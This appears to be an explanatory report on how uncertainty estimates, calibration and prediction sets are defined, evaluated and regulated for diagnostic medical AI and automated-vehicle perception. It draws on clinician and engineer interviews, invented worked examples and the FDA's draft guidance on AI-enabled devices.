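# Uncertainty estimates for AI in medical diagnosis and self-driving cars: what standards, regulators and practitioners require

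## What an uncertainty estimate says and who relies on it

Hospitals use AI systems to read X-rays, CT scans and heart traces. Automated vehicles use them to detect people, vehicles and signs in data from cameras and other sensors. Both make mistakes. An uncertainty estimate is a number, interval or set attached to one output of such a system to show how far that output may be wrong. When uncertainty is high, a radiologist who sees a warning beside a finding can look again, and driving software can slow the car.

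People use the word "uncertainty" for several different quantities, and standards bodies have only begun to distinguish them. *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, a notice from the British standards body BSI about a proposed international document, lists nine published or planned documents on AI and notes that they do not cover uncertainty quantification in detail. *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), a German specification from DIN, has a clause on how existing AI standards use the word "uncertainty".

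### Five quantities that share a name

A class probability is the probability that a classifier assigns to each answer on a fixed list. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of CRASH, a web calculator for patients with a traumatic brain injury, which estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months for a hypothetical 54-year-old. Similarly, a detector in a self-driving car might assign a shape at the kerb an 80% probability of being a pedestrian and a 20% probability of being a cyclist.

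An interval gives a range for a quantity. CRASH gives an interval of 47.7% to 69.3% around its 59% because its developers had a limited number of patients, and another sample of the same size would have produced a somewhat different figure. The width of the interval can matter more than the estimate itself. When Riley and colleagues fitted a model of death after a heart attack to only 500 patients, it gave one person a risk of 24% with an interval from about 8% to 58%, which is little use to anyone choosing a treatment. A self-driving car might estimate the distance to the car in front as 24 metres, with a 95% interval from 22 to 26. An interval around a risk is much harder to test than one around a distance, because a distance can be checked with a tape measure, while nobody ever observes a patient's true risk, only whether the patient recovered.

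A prediction set is a list of possible answers, built to contain the true one with a stated frequency, such as 95%. The set might be {melanoma, benign mole} for a dark patch of skin, or {cyclist, e-scooter rider} for a figure ahead of the car. A long list indicates uncertainty. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set or interval contains the true answer. Conformal prediction, a method that turns any model's scores into prediction sets, guarantees the stated coverage on average if new cases resemble those used for calibration.

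These estimates can fail when an input is unlike anything in the training data (an out-of-distribution input). A classifier has to divide 100% probability among the answers on its list, even if the right answer is missing. Engineers therefore compute a separate score for unfamiliar inputs. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* gives the extreme medical example of a chest X-ray submitted with a question about a knee injury. A driving example might be a lorry lying on its side across the lane, when every lorry in the training images was upright.

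Developers usually publish a system's overall performance instead, sometimes with a confidence interval around its average accuracy. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* points out that such figures give no information about confidence in an individual prediction. In *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, Van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) built a model that uses CT scans to sort tumours of the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone, into low and high risk. Its accuracy was 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 91%. That interval describes the model's accuracy across the whole test, so it is the same for every patient. Likewise, if a car's detector found 97% of the pedestrians in a set of test frames, plus or minus half a percentage point, that figure gives the car's planner no information about the current frame.

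For individual patients, the team measured how close the patient's image features were to the nearest training cases of each class. The model had wrongly classed one low-risk patient as high-risk. The score flagged this error because the patient's features were close to the low-risk examples and far from the high-risk ones. The score is crude, and van Daalen and colleagues also show how it can rate an outlier as acceptable.

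### Noise in the case, gaps in the model

A model can give two scans the same 60% estimate for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the case itself, so more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more or better data could reduce.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* gives a heart trace with a disconnected lead as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, and a rare disease with few training cases as an example of epistemic uncertainty. For driving, *UECP* (2026), a paper on vehicles that share sensor data, attributes aleatoric uncertainty to sensor noise and changeable surroundings, and epistemic uncertainty to limited data and gaps in coverage.

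Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty call for different actions. When the uncertainty is aleatoric, one can measure again (reattach the lead, or slow the car and take a few more camera frames) or, if the measurement can't be improved, accept the uncertainty and manage the risk. When it is epistemic, the system should defer, meaning hand the case to a human or a fallback system, and its developers should collect the kind of data it lacked. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that most clinical AI systems merge both into one confidence score. A clinician may then mistake a gap in the model for a medically difficult case.

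Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026), in *CURE-AI*, describe a hypothetical system that reports 20% uncertainty. If the cause is one missing laboratory value, the system should ask for that test. If the cause is biological variability, it should advise standard care and no further tests. In cancer surgery, it should refer the decision to a human at the same 20%. The scheme is a blueprint that nobody has yet tried with clinicians or patients. It also shows that the labels for types of uncertainty are ambiguous. Zikos and colleagues classify the missing test as epistemic uncertainty, although more training data would not supply this patient's blood result.

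Putting separate numbers on the two is harder than defining them. The usual recipe takes several models that all fit the training data and compares their predictions by entropy, a measure of spread that is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for a 50–50 one:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the single predictions + disagreement between the models

The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between models represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two models both give a tumour a 50% chance of being malignant. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model instead gives 0% and the other 100%, the averaged prediction is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

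Researchers disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty there is even in this toy case. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) describe three conflicting definitions in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between models, it is at its maximum when one model predicts 0% and the other 100%. If it means the number of models that remain plausible, it is close to zero, since only two are left. If it means distance from the training data, the answer depends on where the case lies relative to that data. Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The supposedly aleatoric estimate was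 about as good as the epistemic one for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Estimates of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may also err in the dangerous direction. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that widely used methods overstate the aleatoric part and understate the epistemic part. A clinic that trusted such a split would accept some uncertainty as irreducible when it should have referred the case to a specialist.

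In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) disputes the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind, with a proof that can be illustrated by a driving example. If a manufacturer records only by day, but the meaning of a certain roadside lamp shows only at night, a million more daylight frames leave the odds between two meanings at 50–50, while a single night recording settles the question. The entropy calculation classes this uncertainty as entirely epistemic, yet more of the same data never reduces it. Young therefore proposes three classes: aleatoric, epistemic that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic that only data from another source would reduce. If night frames make up a small share of the recordings, the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to that share. Advice to collect more data is therefore poor unless it specifies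 where to collect it.

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the meanings researchers have given them. They start from the decision to be made and the loss if it is wrong, and define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This definition gives the variance when the loss is squared error, and other measures when the loss is different.

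The two terms are still useful for naming a cause of uncertainty and the action that suits it. But a developer who wants software to route cases using a separate number for each should first show, on cases with known causes, that the two numbers differ.

### Calibration

Calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the patients given an 80% probability of disease have it. In symbols, P(disease | p) = p for every predicted probability p that the model produces. Calibration is a property of groups, so one patient's outcome cannot prove an 80% estimate wrong.

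Calibration differs from accuracy, as ten invented patients show. Three of them are ill.

| Patients | Truth | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | ill | 30% | 99% | 75% |
| 4 | healthy | 30% | 99% | 75% |
| 5–10 | healthy | 30% | 1% | 0% |
| Right at a 50% cut-off | | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Calibrated? | | yes | no | yes |

Model A returns the base rate, the share of ill people in the group, for everyone. It is perfectly calibrated, because 3 of the 10 patients given 30% are ill, and it is useless for telling one patient from another. Model B gets nine patients right. But one of the four people it puts at 99% is healthy, and a surgeon who took 99% at face value and skipped the biopsy would operate on that person. Model C sorts the patients exactly as B does and differs only in its figures. At 75%, most surgeons would want the biopsy. (Ten cases are enough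 for the arithmetic and far too few to measure calibration in earnest.)

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that someone who acts on a calibrated model's probabilities as if they were true gets the best average result possible for anyone who sees only that model's output. With Model A, that result is still poor. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) points out that a miscalibrated forecast containing real information can beat a calibrated one that always returns the base rate.

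Poor calibration can lead doctors to treat too many patients, as Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) show in *Calibration* with two British models of ten-year heart risk. A study of two million patients found that the models ranked patients almost equally well. A patient who went on to have heart disease had received a higher score than one who did not 77.1% of the time with QRISK2-2011 and 77.6% of the time with NICE Framingham. But QRISK2 was well calibrated, while Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while Framingham, despite its slightly better ranking, would select 206, almost twice as many.

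Less is known about the harm miscalibration causes on the road. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) note that nobody had yet measured how sensitive driving software is to miscalibration. They compared two designs on nuPlan, a planning benchmark, and the one that passed uncertainty from perception to planning handled complex scenes better.

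### Minutes in the clinic, a fraction of a second on the road

A person making a diagnosis usually has minutes or more to decide, and can get more information. Van Daalen and colleagues suggest that a doctor who sees a high uncertainty score treat the case like any other hard one, by asking a colleague, ordering a biopsy or blood test, or waiting and watching if the disease is slow. Emergencies shorten the time, but Zikos and colleagues would still allow the software up to two seconds to answer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 28 metres.

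A driverless car has a fraction of a second to decide, too little time to ask anyone. Its nearest equivalent to ordering another test is to slow down and gather more frames. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a racing car that uses its own uncertainty estimate to adjust its speed in this way. Limited time also restricts how engineers can compute the estimate. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes methods that run a network many times on the same image as too slow for a self-driving car, and favours estimates from a single run.

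A self-driving car also constantly makes uncertain detections and cannot brake for each one. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes checking whether resolving an uncertainty would change the planned path. The path may be the same, for example, whether a person on the far pavement is an adult or a teenager.

### Who acts on the estimate

The clinician decides whether to treat, test further or set the AI's output aside. Riley and colleagues suggest working out how much of the uncertainty around a patient's risk falls on each side of the treatment threshold, such as a 5% risk. A 60–40 split might be a reason to get more information before deciding.

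The patient decides whether to accept the test or treatment, and two patients may weigh the same estimate differently. If the estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%, a man of 85 with several other illnesses could reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might worry about the 10% and ask for more tests. Riley and colleagues want models to report such intervals but do not want doctors to pass them on to every patient by default, because some patients find them confusing or distressing.

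In a car, the estimate goes to the motion planner, the software that chooses path and speed. Simeone shows that a decision-maker who cares about the average outcome needs probabilities, but one who wants a guarantee against bad outcomes can use a prediction set and choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. If the set has 95% coverage for the scene at hand, the outcome will be at least as good as that worst result with 95% probability. For example, a planner that receives the set {pedestrian, plastic bag} would brake in case the object is a pedestrian.

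The safety engineer decides whether the system is fit for release, and under which conditions. For an automated vehicle, these conditions are called the operational design domain and include the roads, weather and speeds for which its makers designed it. The decision requires evidence from many cases, above all about unflagged errors, which are wrong outputs that the uncertainty estimate did not mark as doubtful.

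The regulator decides whether the product may go into use and with what restrictions, and rarely sees individual scans or frames. The developer's submission may be an assurance argument (also called a safety case), a structured set of claims and evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

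## What clinicians and vehicle engineers need, and what they are given

When researchers ask clinicians what they want from an AI system, most answers are about the patient they are treating. Vehicle engineers more often ask what numerical target a component must meet and how to tell when it no longer does. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys with fewer than fifty participants, so it is better evidence of which needs exist than of how common they are.

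### What clinicians ask for

*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care clinicians had to imagine an alarm warning that a patient might have a cardiac arrest within minutes, when they had suspected nothing. Good overall accuracy was not enough for them, but they could accept a model that made mistakes if they knew why it fell short. They also saw a certainty score as a useful addition to the prediction.

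They also suggested showing only alerts with very high certainty scores, because they already received too many alerts. That would cut false alarms, but an empty screen could then mean either that the model found no danger or that it found some with a score too low to display.

In an emergency, clinicians want the probability for the patient in front of them more than figures on the model's overall performance. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) asked 19 experienced medical providers what software should display when a patient with severe bleeding might need a transfusion. Fifteen wanted the probability for that patient, and three wanted figures on the model's performance. The response rate was 24%. Radiologists, who have more time, put performance first. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees for *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable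 Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*. Respondents judged an AI output first by the model's performance, then by its confidence, then by the quality of its explanation. The two results are compatible because a doctor needs performance figures when deciding whether to use a tool, and the individual probability once a patient is bleeding.

Clinicians sometimes ask about uncertainty without naming it. For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The experts wanted an uncertainty band around each prediction, while the clinicians wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data. One clinician asked whether a model built on cancer patients at stage N1, a grade of spread to the lymph nodes, would still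 suit someone at N2. This question is about epistemic uncertainty, but a developer who only asks clinicians whether they want an uncertainty estimate could miss it.

The same clinicians had trouble with the AUC (area under the curve), the most common summary of a medical model's performance. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease receives a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. One clinician could work out what the figure meant but not whether it was good. Several wanted to know when a result was reliable enough to base a treatment on, which the AUC does not measure. Some AI experts would have the software block predictions for patients outside its intended group, but one clinician objected that some people in their sixties function like people over eighty, so a doctor should decide.

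The most direct evidence on calibration comes from prescribing rather than diagnosis. Utah is running a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe. Of these, 67.4% would not permit AI to prescribe without a mechanism that halts the system and sends the case to a clinician when confidence falls below a threshold. Respondents also rated two systems with this mechanism, one with calibrated confidence and one without, against a system that never escalates. On a five-point scale from much worse to much better for patient safety, the calibrated system averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06, so respondents thought badly calibrated escalation was worse than none. This is debatable, since even a poor threshold sends some bad cases to a clinician, but it makes sense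 if people relax once they believe a safeguard exists.

The 67.4% does not mean that calibration would persuade these clinicians. For any kind of new prescription, at most 5% supported letting AI prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. Most respondents also came from a single hospital system.

LaRocco and colleagues also tested whether clinicians want to know the cause of the uncertainty. In a scenario where the case itself was ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty), 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted the patient's data with no recommendation. In a scenario where the model lacked relevant experience (epistemic uncertainty), 36.9% wanted the options and 46.9% wanted no recommendation. Clinicians therefore have a use for the distinction, although they disagree about what the system should show, and current methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty poorly.

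Zikos and colleagues propose that clinicians should be able to ask the software why it is uncertain, which component is responsible and whether new evidence would help. For example, if 12 hours of readings from a patient's glucose sensor were missing, the system would withhold insulin advice until the clinician synced the sensor.

The patient and public groups that Riley and colleagues consulted also generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. A representative from a group for Ewing sarcoma, a cancer that mostly affects bone, called it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients everything known about a model if they ask.

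Surveys like these are a weak basis for designing a display. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites dermatology surveys in which patients ranked explainability above accuracy, and a British citizens' jury in which 86–92% preferred accuracy for healthcare when they had to choose between the two. The features clinicians request may also not be the ones that improve their decisions, and it takes an experiment to find out.

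### What vehicle engineers ask for

*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports on seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies, recruited through the Swedish car industry. Every group discussed how to break a safety goal for the whole vehicle down into requirements on its parts. One participant gave the example of a car that must not collide with an object more than once in a billion hours. Somebody has to turn that goal into a figure for the software that detects pedestrians. Another asked whether it would be good enough to detect 99% of objects, or to detect all of them if half the detections were false.

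An average error rate isn't enough to show that a detector is safe, because it doesn't show how the errors cluster. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second and the detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of the frames that contain one. If the misses are scattered, each lasts a tenth of a second and the tracking software fills the gap. But if one pedestrian in a hundred is missed in every frame, perhaps a child in a dark coat at dusk, the average miss rate is still 1% and the car may hit the child.

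An uncertainty estimate attached to each detection would not help that child either, because the system has not detected the child. Engineers need another source of evidence, and one interviewee described running several algorithms and sensors in parallel so that they are unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian.

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people from the automotive and telecommunications industries and from research. The participants found it hard to make a car recognise that it has left its operational design domain, for instance because snow has begun to fall. Detecting this is one job of a runtime monitor, a program that checks a model while it is in use. Five participants had trouble defining the metrics for such a monitor. One asked which score would ensure that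 a classification was correct. A functional safety manager called confidence "really important" and then asked, "But what can actually go wrong here?"

These engineers had confidence scores but didn't know how the scores related to correct behaviour. Calibration would explain part of that relationship, but they would still need to know which errors cause harm.

Even a good estimate can be hard to use in a car. Some interviewees could see only a model's inputs and outputs because the supplier would not reveal the rest. Computing power on board is scarce. One interviewee reported that a second check also rejects some correct detections. The interviewees' main safety standard, ISO 26262, set target failure rates for hardware but none for software.

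Some teams already use uncertainty estimates in development. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023), which drew on the same 19 interviewees and a workshop with 25 participants, describes one team that computes them to find out what kind of data its model still needs. But the industry lacked a common measure of variety in data. One interviewee asked about pedestrians, "Have I covered not just enough children, but also enough variety of children?" Without such a measure, low average uncertainty could mean either a good model or an easy test set.

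More recent work suggests that setting requirements is still a problem. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) conducted 16 interviews between March and June 2025, 13 of them with practitioners. They conclude that written requirements, including accuracy thresholds and acceptable uncertainty margins, often lag behind the models. The quotations they give as support are about object tracking and software updates, so the point about uncertainty margins is largely their own interpretation.

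*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) provides stronger support. It criticises the car industry's AI guidance, ISO/PAS 8800, for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under set conditions but can ask a person to take over. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) likewise calls for research into how uncertainty in perception affects hazard analysis.

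All the interview papers on driving come from researchers in Gothenburg, and two of the papers have the same interviewees. The interviewees include hardly anyone from the American and Chinese robotaxi companies, whose practice may differ.

### Average performance and the individual patient

Consider software that detects 95% of pneumonias on chest X-rays (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of people without pneumonia (its specificity). Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, use this example to show that neither figure tells a doctor whether a patient with a positive result is ill. The answer depends first on how common pneumonia is:

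| Patients with pneumonia, out of 1,000 | Correct positives | False positives | Share of positives that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| 500 | 475 | 50 | 90% |

Even the 51% is an average over everyone with a positive result, from a patient with an obvious white patch on the lung to one whose X-ray barely crossed the threshold. An average can also hide a group for whom the software fails. In an example Toma and Yusupov cite, wrist X-ray classifiers trained on patients of mixed ages had far lower specificity in children, whose bones still have growth plates.

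A doctor treats one patient at a time, and some cases are much harder for the model than others. If the software can identify doubtful cases, reporting only the average withholds that information from the doctor. According to LaRocco and colleagues, Kompa, Snoek and Beam found in 2021 that four widely cited medical models in use could not abstain, so they had to give an answer for every case.

Toma and Yusupov accept that a calibrated model can give a patient an individual probability, such as 87%, but object that it cannot provide the categorical certainty a diagnosis often demands. Many ordinary medical tests can't provide it either, and doctors regularly treat patients based on a probability. This lack of certainty justifies keeping a clinician in charge, but not withholding the probability.

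A more serious objection, and a correct one, is that nobody can check the 87% for one patient, because calibration is a property of groups. In the earlier example of ten patients, Models A and C were both perfectly calibrated, yet A gave patient 1 a 30% probability of illness and C gave 75%. Calibration therefore cannot identify one number as the patient's true risk. A more accurate message on the screen would be "Of 400 patients with a score like this, 300 had the disease", with a note on who the 400 were. That note would also help the Dutch clinicians who wanted to compare their patient with the training population.

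But the objection applies equally to average performance, since nobody can check a sensitivity of 95% on one patient either. A probability can still improve decisions even if nobody can verify it for one person. A surgeon using Model C would order four biopsies and find all three ill patients. With Model A, which gives everyone 30%, the surgeon would have to biopsy all ten or none.

An engineer can check a single interval around a distance, but checking the claim that 95% of such intervals contain the true distance takes many cases. A radiologist can also check a single image flagged as unfamiliar, for example by seeing at once that it shows a knee instead of a chest.

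The objection matters most when a developer claims calibration for narrow groups. Suppose a hospital wants to check, to within 5 percentage points and with 95% confidence, that patients given 80% really have the disease 80% of the time. The number of patients it needs is roughly

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

With only 25 patients, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. Repeating the check for every combination of two sexes, four age bands and ten hospitals would require 80 groups and almost 20,000 patients, all with scores near 80%. For a rare disease, nobody will collect that many. Developers who claim calibration should therefore name the groups in which they tested it, and a doctor whose patient belongs to none of those groups should treat the probability as untested.

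### What papers and products report

Academic studies of medical AI typically report accuracy, sensitivity and AUC on curated datasets, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*. AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged. A study can therefore report an excellent AUC for a model whose probabilities are badly wrong. The Framingham heart-risk model, for example, ranked patients well but overestimated their risk.

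Average precision, a standard score for object detectors, has the same limitation. It summarises precision (the share of detections that are real) and recall (the share of real objects detected) as the confidence threshold changes. Like the AUC, it depends on the order of the confidence scores rather than their values, so a detector can do well on it while giving 99% confidence to detections that are right 70% of the time.

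A more basic question about products is whether anyone has validated them on patients. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites an analysis of 521 AI devices authorised in the United States. Of these, 22 had been validated in randomised trials, 148 prospectively (on patients followed from the start of the study) and 144 retrospectively (on existing records). At least 207 devices, about two in five, therefore had no validation of any of these kinds, and the number is higher if some devices were counted more than once. Yet in a 2024 American Medical Association study of nearly 1,200 physicians, more than 90% wanted comprehensive validation information. These counts do not cover calibration, but a developer without patient data has little basis for claiming that a device is well calibrated.

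According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, most diagnostic systems give clinicians a yes-or-no answer or a risk score with no explanation. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals adopted it, but it performed poorly in outside tests and produced too many alerts. A risk score looks like a probability, but a clinician cannot read it as one unless somebody has checked its calibration.

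Documentation could fill some of the gap. Mingels and colleagues showed their interviewees three formats for describing a model, and none was sufficient. The interviewees preferred the first page of Model Facts, a summary based on the fact boxes that accompany some medicines. However, the example left out the size of the training data and the criteria for excluding patients. AI experts added that developers often write the limitations sections too vaguely.

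Guidelines for authors are beginning to mention uncertainty. *PRIME 2.0* (Kagiyama, Tokodi and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for research on AI in heart imaging, asks authors to document what a prediction represents and, "if applicable", an estimate of its uncertainty. Authors can therefore omit the estimate if they decide it does not apply.

Outsiders know less about the figures that car companies use. The engineers who spoke to Habibullah and colleagues could not disclose their numerical targets because of confidentiality.

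Many of the figures in common use answer a different question from the one the decision-maker has:

| Who decides | Question | Figure usually supplied | Figure that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | How likely is it that this patient has the disease? | Sensitivity, specificity or AUC for a test population | A calibrated probability for this patient, with the number and kind of patients used to check it |
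| Clinician | Did the model learn from patients like this one? | A general description of the training data | A tested score for how unusual this patient is, with the number of similar training cases |
| Clinician | Would another test help? | One combined confidence score | The expected change in the estimate if the test is done |
| Patient | What does this result mean for me? | A diagnosis or a single risk | The risk as a frequency ("20 in 100 people like you"), with an interval for those who want it |
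| Motion planner | What might this object be, and how far away is it? | The likeliest label, with a score of unknown calibration | Calibrated probabilities or a prediction set for the label, and an interval for the distance |
| Engineer designing a runtime monitor | At what score should the car slow down or hand over? | Average precision, or recall and precision over all test frames | The rates of unflagged errors and false alarms at each possible threshold |
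| Safety engineer | How often will a dangerous error go unflagged? | Average accuracy on a test set | Unflagged dangerous errors per hour of driving, for each part of the operational design domain, with an upper confidence limit |
| Regulator | Does the estimate hold for the people and places where the product will be used? | Overall accuracy with a confidence interval | Calibration or coverage for each relevant group, site or driving condition, with sample sizes |

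## What medical-device regulators ask for

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule requiring diagnostic AI systems to report the uncertainty of each result, or a general standard for how well calibrated their probabilities must be. Regulators do ask for several related figures, some of which are required by law, though many are only recommended.

### The FDA's draft guidance

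In the United States, companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most software that reads scans or heart traces. The most detailed American text on the subject is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance on what a company should include in its application.

The guidance has little legal force. In FDA guidance, "should" means that the agency recommends something but does not require it, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. This document is also labelled "Not for Implementation" because it is a draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, October 2026) reports that the FDA put finalising it among its top priorities for fiscal 2027. Companies still have good reason to read the draft, because it draws on the agency's experience of reviewing AI devices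 and reviewers can ask for more information if an application leaves something out.

The FDA considers information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs important because it helps reviewers interpret those outputs. But its recommendations cover several different quantities, as an invented example of software that assesses photographs of moles shows:

| What the FDA recommends | What a company might report | What remains unknown |
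|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals on all performance estimates | The software detects 90% of melanomas (95% interval 88% to 92%) | How likely it is that this patient's mole is a melanoma |
| Repeatability and reproducibility studies, where suitable | Five photographs of the same mole receive scores between 70% and 74% | Whether any of those scores is right |
| Calibration analysis, as one option for risk scores | Of 200 moles with scores near 70%, 140 were melanomas | Whether the scores are as reliable for kinds of patients missing from the test |
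| A public description of the statistical confidence of predictions, "as applicable" | Possibly any of the above, or a probability for each patient | Which of them the company has to describe |

The guidance sets no threshold for any of these quantities and prescribes no method for computing an uncertainty estimate.

The FDA is firmest about confidence intervals. For the main result of a study, it expects a company to set a performance goal in advance and compare it with the less favorable end of the interval, because the estimate alone ignores sampling error. Suppose the goal is to detect at least 85% of melanomas. Software that finds 90 out of 100 has an interval from about 83% to 94%, so it fails. Software that finds 900 out of 1,000 has an interval from about 88% to 92%, so it passes. The FDA also warns against treating several observations of one patient as if they came from different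 people, because doing so makes the interval too narrow.

A repeatability study measures the same patient several times under the same conditions, while a reproducibility study changes the conditions, such as the operator or the camera. The FDA suggests reporting the standard deviation of the model's score across measurements of the same patient. This standard deviation captures measurement noise, which is one source of aleatoric uncertainty.

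However, these studies do not compare the output with the correct diagnosis. If a model gives a harmless mole a 95% probability of melanoma every time, its repeatability is perfect. A model can be just as consistent about a disease that was not in its training data, so the study may also fail to detect epistemic uncertainty. Some devices cannot be studied this way, because repeated X-rays would expose patients to unnecessary radiation, and a heart monitor cannot repeat a measurement of a changing heartbeat.

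Calibration is closer to what clinicians need. The FDA asks companies to explain any calibration of the model's output, and says that software for forecasting a patient's health may need calibration analysis. For devices that give a continuous risk score, it lists the calibration plot as one possible method of evaluation, along with the ROC curve and decision curve analysis. The ROC curve shows how sensitivity and specificity change with the threshold, and decision curve analysis weighs the benefit of treating ill patients against the harm of treating healthy ones. A company that chose only the ROC curve could miss poor calibration, because the curve and the area under it (AUC) reflect only how the model ranks patients.

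(Elsewhere in the guidance, "calibration" means the adjustment of equipment by its users. A search for the word therefore turns up passages that have nothing to do with probabilities.)

The guidance ends with a model public summary for fictional software that looks for "Disease X" in heart traces. The software gives the clinician one of three messages: the disease is present, the disease is unlikely, or the recording is too poor to use. None of the messages includes the probability that the patient has the disease. The summary gives intervals for the software's sensitivity (87%) and specificity (83%), but not for the share of positive results that are correct (56%).

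The 56% figure applies to a population in which 20% of people have the disease, as in the example's development data. In a clinic where only 2% of patients had it, about 9% of positive results would be correct. The FDA's example therefore gives doctors less information than the clinicians interviewed by Tonekaboni and colleagues wanted, although it follows most of the agency's advice.

The recommendations on labelling may help clinicians more. US law requires a device's labelling to contain adequate directions for use. For AI devices, the FDA recommends that companies also use the labelling to explain what the output means, how well the device works for important subgroups and its known limitations. For example, a company might disclose that the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. This would describe epistemic uncertainty in words instead of a number,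 and would partly answer the Dutch clinicians who asked whether a model had learned from patients like theirs.

Companies that display a confidence score should explain what it means. The FDA's advice on labelling covers any extra metric that gives context to an output. The FDA also warns that poorly designed explanations and visualisations can significantly mislead users, and recommends testing them. The same reasoning applies to a confidence score, because a doctor may read "confidence: 90%" as a 90% chance of disease when the developer meant something else.

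The FDA generally wants results broken down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, hospital and equipment. A study needs a reasonable number of patients in each subgroup, but not enough to prove good performance there unless the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. This makes studies affordable, but it also lets a device reach the market with calibration barely tested in some of the groups it will be used on.

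### Cases the software declines to read

Some devices discard poor images before making a diagnosis. The FDA is concerned that this can make a device look better than it is, because the discarded images may show difficult cases. It gives the example of two hypothetical skin-disease apps that share a diagnostic model. The app that rejects more photographs may have higher measured accuracy only because it diagnosed fewer of the hard cases.

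The effect can be large, as some invented figures show:

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 200 | 50 |
| Correct among those read | 760 of 800 (95%) | 874 of 950 (92%) |
| Correct if every rejection counts as an error | 76% | 87% |

For image-quality filters, the FDA recommends reporting the proportion rejected and repeating the analysis under the worst-case assumption, as in the last row. Developers should do the same when a system defers cases because its uncertainty estimate is high. Otherwise, a company could reach almost any accuracy by deferring enough patients.

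The worst case is too harsh a measure of the whole service, though. If a dermatologist examines the 200 patients App A rejected, many will be diagnosed correctly. But the dermatologist's accuracy on those cases, which may be harder than average, is missing. Without it, nobody can tell whether deferral reduced errors or only moved them from the software to a person.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

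Generative AI systems, such as chatbots, produce text or other content in response to open-ended requests. The range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test, according to MedTech Dive's account of an August 2026 FDA paper. The FDA therefore proposes a competency-based assessment modelled on the exams and supervision that doctors go through.

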